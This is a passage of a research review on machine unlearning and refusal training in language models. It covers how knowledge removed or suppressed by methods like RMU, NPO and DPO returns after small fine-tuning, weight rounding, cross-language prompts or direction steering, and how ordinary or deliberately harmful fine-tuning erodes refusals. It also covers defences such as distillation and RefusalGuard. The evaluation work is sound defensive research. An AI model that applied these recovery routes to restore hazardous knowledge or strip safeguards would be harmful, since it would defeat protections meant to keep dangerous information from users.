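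French therefore went from suppressed to almost removed within 1,000 steps, about 1% of pretraining. The gap between losing the behaviour and losing the knowledge was much narrower than in the grammar, so suppressed knowledge in language models may not always last for a very long time. Results were similar for English and Turkish, and for training without weight decay. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports a more durable trace in a speech model, which relearned its lost first language faster than control models did, an advantage that depended on its earliest layers.

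The evidence from larger models is thin. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on Python files formatted in one style, and report a similar separation only "in limited cases". Refusal training also differs from leaving rules out because the forbidden subject keeps appearing in its prompts. A model that has to recognise the subject to refuse may preserve more knowledge of it.

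### Facts that return without retraining

Recall of old facts can fluctuate while a model learns new ones. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on facts about new people. When the new facts shared answers with only one group of old biographies, recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered even though those biographies never reappeared, and then slowly declined. When the new facts shared answers with both groups, recall of both declined without a partial recovery.

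A two-layer memory reproduces the collapse and recovery. Each fact's key has one part shared by all facts and one part unique to that fact. If the new answers all come from one region of the vocabulary, the updates reinforce one another and, through the shared part of the keys, shift every hidden state in the same direction. The shift favours the new answers and hides old answers from other regions, but leaves the differences between the old facts largely intact.

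The recovery depends on a step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length; without it, the old facts never came back. If a fact's own part has length 1 and the shift, at a right angle to it, has length 3, the fact's own part is only about 0.32 of the rescaled state's length. Making this part smaller helps the network early on, because the new facts' own parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, it has to use those parts to tell the facts apart, so training shrinks the shift and the old facts become readable again. But changes specific to each old fact keep building up and cause the slow decline.

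Subtracting the common shift also prevented the collapse in the transformer. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts while accuracy on new ones stayed the same. Palit and colleagues did not study refusals, but the shift resembles the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues erased, and a stock apology is an extreme case of new answers concentrated in one place.

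### Silencing one feature of an entangled pair

Facts may also survive suppression because they share parts of the hidden state with things the model still needs. The tiny network that Samanta and colleagues studied compresses 16 features into four numbers, then reports the strength of each feature. Several features must therefore share a direction. In the clearest case, the researchers put features A and B at opposite ends of the same axis. Removing that axis from the hidden states reduced detection of B to chance but more than doubled the error in reporting A. Training the network not to report B left its report of A unchanged.

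They had frozen the part of the network that computes the hidden state, so the survival of B there was guaranteed and is no evidence that training tends to preserve it. The useful result is about recovery. When only A and B vary, the output for B is

output = max(0, z), with z = q × (B − A) + b

where q is positive and b is a fixed number called the bias. Suppression makes the bias so low that z almost never rises above zero. The table works this through with invented numbers: q = 0.5, features of strength 1, a suppressed bias of −1 and an original bias of −0.1.

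| Input | z after suppression | Output | Absolute value of z | Output with the original bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A only | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Neither | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Taking the absolute value makes the silent output rise, but it rises least when B is present. Restoring the bias makes the output respond to B alone. Samanta and colleagues scored both changes by how often an input with B gets a higher output than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Across 100 networks, the average was 0.505 after suppression, 0.815 with the bias restored and 0.159 with the absolute value. A test that measured only whether the output had risen would have counted the absolute value as a recovery. Even with the bias restored, the output detected just 35.5% of the inputs with B at a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

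Recovery failed more often in less artificial versions of the network. With an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias raised the score to only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. When the researchers let the part that computes the hidden state change at full speed during suppression, restoring the bias gave a score of 0.501. Some failures occur because A and B share an axis. An input with A at 0.3 and no B makes the same contribution to the hidden state as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so a method that reads only the hidden state cannot always tell them apart.

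The internal signal for B also faded when the researchers trained only the other outputs. A control suggests that it faded because B interfered with those outputs, since the signal did not change when the researchers set B to zero in every training input. B was independent of the other features, so it could only disturb their outputs. A correlated feature might have survived better because it could have been useful for those outputs. The remaining signal was also fragile. A flexible probe could still detect it, but the probe's score fell to 0.506 after the researchers added a little noise to the hidden states.

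### Erased clauses that come back

In Samanta's network, training on other material weakened a suppressed feature. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* that such training could also bring erased knowledge back. They trained two-layer networks on logical formulas, each made of several clauses such as "x₁ and x₄ and x₉ and x₁₂". The network should answer yes if every input in at least one clause is on. For each clause, certain first-layer neurons have large positive weights on its inputs, so the researchers could check whether an erased clause was still there in the weights.

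Three methods were used to erase a clause. Gradient ascent reverses training on that clause. The task-vector method trains a copy to be better at the clause, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on data without the clause. The table shows how many epochs, or passes through the data, each network then needed to recognise 80% of the inputs that satisfied the erased clause. The medians for training on other clauses cover only the runs that reached 80% within 60 epochs.

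| Erasure method | Clauses share inputs | Epochs, trained on erased clause | Epochs, trained on other clauses | Runs that failed on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | No | 7 | 37 | 54% |
| Gradient ascent | Yes | 6 | 25 | 17% |
| Task vector | No | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Task vector | Yes | 5 | 6 | 0% |
| Distillation | No | 17 | – | 100% |
| Distillation | Yes | 14 | 59 | 94% |

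Gradient ascent and the task-vector method barely changed the direction of the weights that encoded the clause, and the clause often returned after either method. Recovery was more reliable when clauses shared inputs, which supports the idea that shared features help suppressed knowledge return.

The distilled networks never learned the clause, so they can serve as a rough control for the networks that had it removed. When trained directly on the erased clause, the other networks needed 36 to 59% as many epochs to learn it as the distilled ones did. The control is imperfect because the distilled networks also failed to learn the clause within 60 epochs when trained on data covering all the clauses together.

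A network that answers yes to everything would pass the 80% threshold, which is the weakness that the absolute-value test exposed. Kodama and colleagues also measured false alarms but did not include them in their definition of recovery. A general drift towards yes would probably have helped the distilled networks too, so it can't easily explain the whole result.

To see how the clauses returned, Kodama and colleagues compared the weight change that would undo the erasure with the weight change produced by training on other clauses. They computed the share of the second change that lay along the first. Random changes would give about 0.3 to 0.4 for clauses of these sizes. The averages were between 0.96 and 1.00 after task-vector erasure and between 0.77 and 0.99 after gradient ascent, so they conclude that recovery reverses the original edit rather than occurring by chance.

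A score near 1 on this measure does not prove that training reversed the erasure. The inputs in a clause play equal roles, so training may raise or lower all their weights together. The measure uses lengths and ignores sign, so if erasure lowered four weights by 0.1 each, raising them all by 0.05 would score 1, and so would lowering them all by another 0.05. Clauses that nobody had erased also often scored close to 1. The return of the behaviour makes a reversal likely, but confirming it would require a signed measure.

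### What further training does under each mechanism

Training on other material should affect suppressed knowledge differently depending on whether the mechanism is slow drift, shared features or reversal of the original edit. Drift should make the knowledge fade whatever the new data contain. With shared features, the result depends on whether the other tasks use the suppressed feature or suffer interference from it. Reversal should bring the knowledge back, provided the edit was small and the new data favour the original arrangement of the weights. Reversal would also be consistent with refusals returning quickly under reversed training.

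All three can operate in one model at different times. Kodama and colleagues trained for only 60 epochs at a low learning rate, while Luo and colleagues trained for millions of steps, so reversal was more likely to appear in the first study and drift in the second. Palit's transformer recovered and later slowly declined within a single run.

The "other material" can also be more or less closely related to the suppressed knowledge. Kodama's networks trained on clauses from the formula they already knew. In unlearned language models, Yoon and colleagues found that text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material revived it much more than text that resembled the test questions. Training data that share no facts with the suppressed knowledge can still activate the parts of the network that hold it.

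Varying the learning rate could help separate these effects in a larger model. If halving the rate roughly quadruples the time until suppressed knowledge fades, random drift is the likely cause. If it only doubles the time, the new data are probably pushing the weights steadily in one direction, and different data might push them back.

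## Testing whether unlearning removes knowledge

Small networks can retain a rule long after they stop using it. Unlearning is meant to prevent this in large models. If models regain unlearned facts as easily as facts they were trained to withhold, further training may be able to do little more than suppress what models learned in pretraining.

### Three ways to unlearn

A developer usually starts with a forget set, which is text about whatever the model should lose, and a retain set of text about what it should keep. The oldest approach is to raise the loss on the forget set. A common version, gradient difference, uses

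loss = − (loss on forget set) + α × (loss on retain set)

where α sets how much the developer cares about keeping the rest. The first term has no floor. Cutting the probability of "Canberra" from 1 to 0.01 improves this loss by 4.6, and so does cutting it from 0.01 to 0.0001, so training keeps pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer and may damage other abilities. One remedy is MaxEnt, among the methods tested by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. It trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads the forget set, which gives the training a natural place to stop.

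Preference-style methods borrow from DPO. A developer can use DPO directly, with a refusal or "I don't know" as the better reply and the true answer as the worse one. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) drops the better reply and keeps only the penalty:

loss = (2/β) × log( 1 + (p/p₀)^β )

Here p is the model's probability for the unwanted answer, and p₀ is that probability before unlearning. With β = 1, once p falls to a hundredth of p₀, NPO pushes against the answer with about a fiftieth of its starting strength, whereas gradient difference would keep pushing.

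Some unlearning methods disrupt the model's internal representations, using a loss that doesn't include its replies. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). When the model reads text from the forget set, RMU pushes its hidden states at chosen layers towards a random direction. Later layers then receive noise instead of a usable representation of the subject, and the model tends to write gibberish. On other text, RMU keeps the hidden states close to their original values.

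### Unlearning compared with refusal training

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether these methods did anything that ordinary safety training did not. They compared three altered versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. One was a published RMU version. They trained the other two themselves, using NPO for one and using DPO to make the other refuse questions on the same dangerous subjects.

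The test used the 1,273 four-option questions in the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The option with the highest probability counted as the model's answer, so a model couldn't lower its score just by declining to reply. Guessing would score 25%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and includes MMLU scores as a check on general knowledge.

| Version | Biology | After fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | After erasing internal directions | MMLU |
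|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | – | – | 58.1 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 45.1 | 52.1 |
| DPO refusals | 27.9 | 57.0 | 50.7 | 49.7 |

Fine-tuning on ten examples without the hazardous material restored 92% of the accuracy lost to RMU, 80% of that lost to DPO and 66% of that lost to NPO. By this measure, RMU protected the knowledge less well than refusal training with DPO did. The RMU model gained about 400 correct answers, which ten harmless texts could hardly have taught it. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully.

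Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO because it best resisted attempts to recover the knowledge. Some of its missing accuracy may be due to general damage to the model, as its MMLU score had fallen by six points. But the DPO version lost even more on MMLU and still recovered more of its biology knowledge, so damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Łucki and colleagues computed the directions in the table from the difference between the original model and each altered version on the forbidden subjects. These directions differ from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described. Erasing the refusal direction should bring the answers back if an unlearned model is only refusing in another form. But RMU's training contains no refusals, and its gibberish comes from scrambled hidden states. Erasing the refusal direction from such a model can therefore stop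 it refusing without bringing back any answers, and a developer who runs only this test could declare the knowledge removed when it is intact.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Fine-tuning can teach facts as well as uncover them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate the two. They start from a strict definition. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the model's weights after ordinary training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

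I( U(θ) ; Y ) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, then in a world where the founding year was 1949, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They unlearn a whole collection of facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. They choose facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unconnected events. Any correct answers on the test facts, beyond guessing, should then come from the model. In Llama 3 8B, they retrained on 628 questions, tested on 157, and reported

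recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains on false answers, as long as unlearning had done little harm to the model's other knowledge. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained material to 25%, retraining brought back much of the forgotten material.

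The recovery rate does not correct for guessing, so it can overstate how much knowledge came back. Suppose the original model scores 70% after retraining and the unlearned one scores 62%, which gives a recovery rate of 89%. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, and its recovery rate would be 36%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the unlearned model's recovery rate to 82%, which still means that most of the knowledge came back.

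The same correction applies to the paper's most encouraging result. Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the model on randomly generated birthdays and then applied unlearning to them. RMU again hid the facts without removing them, but gradient difference and false answers had recovery rates below 35%. These two methods may have removed the birthdays almost completely, because a control model never trained on them scored 31.2% after retraining. That would be a recovery rate of 31% even if the original model had a perfect score.

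Unlearning can therefore remove knowledge rather than only suppress it, at least for invented facts that a model learned recently in fine-tuning. This gives developers little reason to expect the same for chemistry learned in pretraining. Benchmarks built on invented facts may also make unlearning methods look more effective than they are.

A test for whether unlearning removes knowledge needs evidence that it can detect hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then trained only the upper half to hide them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, though the facts were still in the lower layers. Retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. The test could still miss facts that are hidden separately in different places, since uncovering some would not uncover the others. A low recovery rate is therefore weaker evidence of removal than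 a high rate is of suppression.

### The form of the sentence

How well harmless text revives forgotten facts seems to depend less on its topic than an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested. In BLUR, text about Harry Potter revived forgotten facts about Harry Potter better than text about wizards in general, and nonsense filler did least. Yoon and colleagues found that the sets of text differed in size. One pass through a larger set involves more training steps, so the comparison had partly measured the amount of training. When they gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best result during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, filler did about as well as text on the subject.

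The main experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to forget ten of these authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. They then fine-tuned it either on other facts about those ten or on questions in the same form about the names of different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the other facts restored none of the forgotten names, even with long training, while fine-tuning on the questions in the same form restored names within a few updates.

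The questions and answers about the forgotten authors included their names, so this text contained more of the answer, yet it recovered less. A correct reply also had to include an invented person's exact full name, which is nearly impossible to guess. The experiment is therefore unusually good evidence that the model still held the names and that unlearning had mostly blocked a kind of sentence.

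If so, a more varied forget set should help, and Yoon and colleagues report that it does. When they paraphrased the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning, harmless fine-tuning revived less of the unlearned material, unlearning was faster, and the model kept more of its other abilities. Varied examples also made refusals cover more situations and take longer to reverse, so unlearning and refusal training may share the same weakness.

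### Other languages and outdated code

A fact can also survive in a language that the unlearning did not use. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught a model about TOFU's fictional authors in one language, made it unlearn some of them in the same or another language, and scored how often its replies matched the correct answers. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

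| Taught in | Score before unlearning | Unlearned in | Score afterwards, asked in the first language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | English | 3 |
| English | 93 | German | 76 |
| German | 90 | German | 4 |
| German | 90 | English | 49 |
| Turkish | 99 | English | 44 |
| Turkish | 99 | Chinese | 82 |

Unlearning in a different language often left most of the knowledge in place. It changed the later layers, which turn meaning into words of a particular language, much more than the early ones. Steering the hidden states along a single direction recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma-2-9B, across languages and without further training.

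These models had to forget only two authors at a time. Xiang and colleagues also relied mainly on DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred reply, though they ran gradient ascent and NPO as well. Łucki and colleagues treat this as ordinary refusal training, so the 50% and 90% figures may be better evidence about refusals than about methods designed to delete knowledge.

Unlearning can be tested on harmless knowledge in programming, where developers want coding models to stop using features that a software library has withdrawn. *Suppression is not Deletion*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested four unlearning methods on coding models with about 7 billion parameters. A linear probe could distinguish outdated features from current ones as well after unlearning as before. A small amount of fine-tuning brought the outdated code back in two model families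 and for two libraries. If the fine-tuning data left out the features being tested, this second result is more persuasive, because the probe might only have detected the wording of the code.

### Knowledge that returns after compression

In all these fine-tuning tests, the new data may have taught the model something. Compression avoids this problem because it adds no new facts. Companies and hobbyists often compress a model by storing its weights in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that storing an unlearned model's weights in four bits each can bring back a substantial part of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

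A weight stored in four bits can take only 16 values. Suppose neighbouring values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so rounding erases the change. Unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities tend to make small changes, which rounding can easily erase. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, can also undo unlearning that worked mainly through those weights.

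Rounding a model's weights cannot supply the name of an invented author or the answer to a biology question. If an unlearned model can give a specific answer only after rounding, and guessing can't explain it, the information was still in the weights. A developer can also restore information by accident by releasing a compressed copy of an unlearned model that was tested only at full precision.

### Questions that miss what a model still knows

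An unlearned fact can sometimes reappear without any change to the model. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a benchmark that tests each fact with direct, reverse and indirect questions. For the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, a direct question is how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question is which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question refers to the disaster of January 1986 without naming the shuttle. SUITE covers 25 facts in all three forms, with 15 wordings of each, and the model counts as having forgotten a fact only if no wording brings it out.

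The table shows the percentage of facts that Llama-3.2-3B still revealed after unlearning. For the first two columns of figures, the researchers made the model unlearn the topic using only direct questions. For the last column, they used a broader set that included reverse questions.

| Method | Direct questions | All questions | All questions, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 100 | – |
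| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 12 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Testing with direct questions alone would have made RMU look almost completely successful, even though every fact could still be extracted from the model. Broader training data greatly improved NPO's results but did not help RMU, so the failures were due partly to the data and partly to the method.

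The strict scoring overstates how much knowledge survives unlearning. With 45 wordings per fact, a model that had an independent 2% chance of guessing each one correctly would get at least one right for about 60% of the facts. Reverse questions are especially easy to guess, since NASA flew only five shuttles in space and lost two. Testing a control model that had never read about the accident would show how many facts can be guessed. Gradient difference left only 4% of the facts after broader training, so lucky guesses cannot be very common, though unlearning may also have pushed that model away from answers it would otherwise have guessed.

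Unlearning also affected questions it was not meant to affect. Before unlearning, the model answered 44% of questions about the shuttle Challenger that were unrelated to the accident. Gradient difference, RMU and JensUn++ each reduced this to 0% when trained on direct questions. When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", the RMU model wrote "Answer" repeatedly. A method can therefore prevent the model from answering unrelated questions that contain a word, yet still let it reveal the fact when a question avoids that word.

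JensUn++, designed by Peleg and colleagues, has the best score in the table, and it trains the model to refuse. SUITE examines the model's replies but does not test whether retraining the model or rounding its weights would bring the facts back. The 0% score therefore shows very thorough suppression, but not whether the facts were removed.

### When recovery does not prove suppression

Many recovery studies have no control model. *Suppression or Deletion*, a study of image classifiers, shows why this matters. It made classifiers forget one class, such as birds, and then replaced certain internal features of each classifier with features from the original classifier. If a classifier then recognised birds again, the study concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the class.

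One of their 12 methods was to retrain a general-purpose image model without any pictures from the class, which should have been close to a control. After the replacement, its accuracy on birds rose from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. The researchers think this happened because the model had already learned the features of birds in its earlier training. If they are right, retraining only the last stage does not remove what a model learned before it.

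The intervention alone could also have produced the result. The researchers moved each feature by ten times the distance between the two models, well beyond anything the original classifier would produce. The retrained classifier had never learned to label a picture "bird", so it may have chosen that label only because the altered state resembled none of the other classes. Copying features from the original classifier also imports information about birds. Running the same test on a classifier trained from scratch without any birds would have shown how much of the apparent recovery comes from the test itself. The one method with no recovery at any layer reset some of the network's layers, which might have deleted the class or left the network unable to use the imported features.

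A model can pick the right letter on a multiple-choice test without being able to explain or use the answer. Łucki and colleagues found prompts that raised the RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9%, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident. The score therefore overstates how much knowledge was recovered for someone who wants working instructions. A score far below chance is also suspicious, because a model could hardly avoid the correct answers that often without retaining information about them.

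When questions rest on the same piece of information, retraining a model on some of them can teach it the answers to others, which looks like recovery of unlearned knowledge. Deeb and Roger found such questions in WMDP and filtered them out before running their test. For the random birthdays, their control confirmed that retraining on some didn't teach the model others. They had no such control for facts from pretraining, since every version of Llama 3 was trained on text about the twentieth century. Their 88% result therefore depends on the assumption that learning the year of one event doesn't help with another, which is plausible but harder to verify.

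Reporting only the best result also inflates measured recovery. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, checked accuracy after each of six passes through the data and kept the highest score. With 157 four-option questions and two runs, a model that only guessed would reach about 31% this way if the checks were independent, almost exactly what their control scored. Someone trying to extract the facts could not choose as well, because picking the best version requires knowing the answers. But stopping every run at a fixed point produced misleading results in the BLUR benchmark. The fairest procedure is to search for the best setting on one set of facts, report the result on another, and run the same search on a control.

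These flaws affect how much knowledge seems to have been recovered more than whether any was. They can't easily explain why 400 biology answers returned after ten harmless texts, or why exact names returned after training on other people's names.

### Distilling the model into a fresh network

Developers might respond by trying to make an unlearned model imitate a retrained one more closely, but common methods leave a clear gap. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured the distance between the probabilities of unlearned models and those of a model retrained without the forget set, where zero means they match exactly. On TOFU, gradient ascent and NPO ended between 0.7 and 1.2 away, while methods that steer a model back towards an earlier state ended about 0.1 away.

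Lee and colleagues tested whether a model loses knowledge when it is trained to match the outputs of a model that never had it. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's probabilities on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they taught both models Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened when the skill to be forgotten was multiplication and division. Matching a retrained model's outputs, however closely, therefore doesn't guarantee that the knowledge has been removed.

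A new network with random weights, however, learned Korean about as slowly as the control after training on the same imitation task. It had no knowledge of Korean to begin with, and the control's replies contained no Korean for it to copy. Training a new network to imitate another model is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models.

In practice, developers have no perfect control model to copy, so Lee and colleagues distilled models unlearned with gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU. The distilled copies resisted relearning much better than the originals, and some were nearly as resistant as a model retrained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the initial unlearning had worked. In the arithmetic test, the RMU model scored 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forbidden operations, compared with 80% and 1.3%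 for the MaxEnt model. The distilled copy of the RMU model was also less robust than that of the MaxEnt model.

Starting from random weights is almost as expensive as training a new model. To save computing, the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of discarding it, and then repairing it by distillation:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × noise

The model is unchanged when α = 0 and becomes a fresh network when α = 1 and β = 1. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 before the noise is added. More damage made the unlearned skill harder to relearn but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was about as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% as much computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires labels for all of it.

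That is still a lot of compute. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days of base training, so if the same proportion held, making it forget one subject this way would take 28 to 38 days. A company that was going to distil its model anyway would need little extra compute to unlearn first.

The evidence for larger models and real hazards is much weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version, with α = 0.25 and no noise, to Google's Gemma-2-2B and tested it on WMDP. It slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods designed to resist relearning achieved a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. The researchers suspect the cause was too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as pretraining used. They also had no version of Gemma trained without the hazardous material for comparison, so they couldn't measure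 how close they came to removing the knowledge.

Distillation copies whatever the unlearned model still outputs. If that model answers reverse questions about a fact, or states the fact in German, the new network can learn it from those replies. A developer therefore has to suppress the knowledge thoroughly before distilling, and SUITE shows that a narrow set of test questions can easily miss remaining knowledge.

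## How long safeguards last under further training

Distilling a model into a fresh network can make unlearned material slower to relearn, but no safeguard inside the weights is permanent, because anyone who has the weights can keep training the model until it learns the material again from scratch. A safeguard's durability therefore means how much further training it can withstand, and of what kind.

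### Durability as a curve

Durability is best described by a function of two things:

F(n, D) = share of test requests on which the safeguard fails after n steps of training on data D

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without a defence and measured how often it complied with harmful requests as training progressed.

| Checkpoint | Harmful requests answered, no defence (%) | With the defence (%) |
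|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 100 | 11 | 8 |
| 200 | 17 | 9 |
| 400 | 23 | 10 |
| 700 | 31 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 12 |

Suppose a regulator accepts any model that answers fewer than 20% of harmful requests after fine-tuning. The undefended model passes at checkpoint 200 and fails at checkpoint 400, although the curve shows no unusual change between them. With a 10% limit, it fails at checkpoint 100. The defended model stays under the 20% limit throughout, but a pass doesn't show that its failure rate was still rising when the test ended.

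In other cases, safeguards may fail suddenly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work which found that refusals survive small random changes to the weights but collapse abruptly as the changes grow. A model tested just before that point would look safe.

How long a safeguard lasts depends as much on the training data as on the number of training steps. The result of a thousand steps on cooking questions is weak evidence about the result of a thousand steps on harmful answers, and vice versa. Any such result is also only an upper limit on durability, because a better-chosen attack might succeed sooner.

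### Customisation and tampering

A hospital that fine-tunes a chat model on its appointment letters to get better letters may weaken the model's refusals by accident. Someone who wants forbidden information tries to remove the refusals deliberately. They choose training data for that purpose, train until the model stops refusing, and start again with other settings if it doesn't.

The two cases call for different tests and different defences. Tests for the hospital's case should measure the typical result of ordinary training, while tests for deliberate tampering should measure the most successful attempt, since an attacker needs only one. The hospital will use a safer training method if it is cheap, but an attacker who has the weights will leave it out. Such a method can therefore restrain a hostile user only when a company runs the fine-tuning itself, on data that its customers send in.

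### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on school mathematics, medical exam questions and general instructions. Although the training data were harmless, the resulting models complied with 35 to 37% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. Ten deliberately harmful examples raised the figure to about 70%. Even the accidental loss of refusals is large enough to matter to any company that customises a model and assumes it will still refuse harmful requests.

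The size of the effect varies a good deal between studies. Bach and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions, and its compliance with AdvBench requests rose from 3.2% to 9.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B, compliance rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. When they trained the models on four harmless tasks in a row, average compliance across the stages was 44.2% for Llama and 36.7% for Qwen.

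### Choosing the training examples

Bach and colleagues suspected that a minority of training examples did most of the damage to a model's safeguards. They scored each example by the length of its gradient, which lists the changes to the weights that would reduce the loss on that example fastest. An example with a longer gradient tends to change the weights more. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on different fifths of the Dolly data. The fifth with the longest gradients raised compliance with harmful requests to 18.4%, while the fifth closest to the median raised it to only 5.8%.

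Many of the high-gradient examples had one-word answers where a chat model would normally write a paragraph. Whatever their subject, they seem to do damage because they clash with the style the model learned in alignment. Training on them also left the model's predictions closer to those of its base version than training on moderate-gradient examples did, which fits the rebound that Ji and colleagues described.

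For each batch of training data, the defence discards examples with unusually high or low loss, computes gradients for the rest, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median length. The table gives averages over the four stages of training. The task score is accuracy on mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, all data (%) | Random sample (%) | Selected examples (%) | Task score, all data | Task score, selected examples |
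|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 54.2 | 58.1 |

The random sample is the right comparison because training on less data damages safeguards less, however the data is chosen. Selection still preserves safeguards clearly better than random sampling in all three models, without lowering average task performance. On HarmBench, a second and more varied set of attacks, Llama complied with 27.8% of requests after ordinary training, 17.2% after training on random samples and 5.0% after training on selected ones.

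Llama's 18.3% average, however, has a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute to differences between the four training stages. A company that stopped after a bad stage would have a model much less safe than the average suggests. The method also needs 51% more computation. Picking the shortest gradients instead of medium-length ones lowered compliance further, to 13.3% for Llama and 3.0% for Qwen3, but reduced task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

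I am less convinced by the claim that the problem comes from particular examples and not just from the size of their gradients. The evidence for it is that clipping, which caps gradient size, reduced Qwen2.5's compliance only from 36.7% to 31.2%. But the training algorithm in these experiments already rescales gradients before using them, so a cap changes little. The defence works the same way whichever explanation is right.

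### Protecting the refusal directions

Asif and Amiri keep all the training data and restrict what training can change. They start with refusal directions like those Wollschläger and colleagues found. As the undefended Llama trained, its internal states for harmful prompts became less aligned with these directions. The share of each training update that fell along them rose from 12% to 46%, and the model complied with harmful requests more often as that share rose.

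Their method, RefusalGuard, leaves the model's weights alone and learns small edits to its hidden states. It trains these edits with

loss = task loss + λ × (squared length of the part of each edit that lies along the refusal directions)

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the first is its component along the refusal direction. An edit that adds 3 to the first number and 4 to the second incurs a penalty of 9λ, all from the change to the first. The penalty therefore favors changing the second number during training.

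Varying only λ gives the clearest evidence that the penalty matters. At λ = 0, Llama ended up complying with 41% of harmful requests and had a task score of 78.1%. At λ = 0.1 the figures were 12% and 77.2%, and at λ = 0.5 they were 7% and 74.9%. Most of the drop in compliance therefore came by λ = 0.1, where the task score was only 0.9 points lower. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced compliance by another 5 points but lowered the task score by a further 2.3.

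After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, the defended Llama complied with 3.5% of AdvBench requests, compared with 36% after ordinary fine-tuning, and lost 1.7 points of accuracy on the mathematics. After training on ten harmful examples, it complied with under 1% of requests, but the defence lowered its scores on the three ability tests by 6.5 to 9 points.

In the same results, Asif and Amiri report the share of replies that received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating, and these figures are hard to reconcile with the low compliance rates. The share was 24% for the model with 3.5% compliance and 21% for the one with under 1%. A reply might open with a refusal and then give harmful content, in which case the compliance rates overstate the protection. By the harmfulness rating, the defence reduced severe failures after mathematics training from 42% to 24%, which is a real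 gain but much smaller than the compliance rates suggest.

### Models that never learned the material

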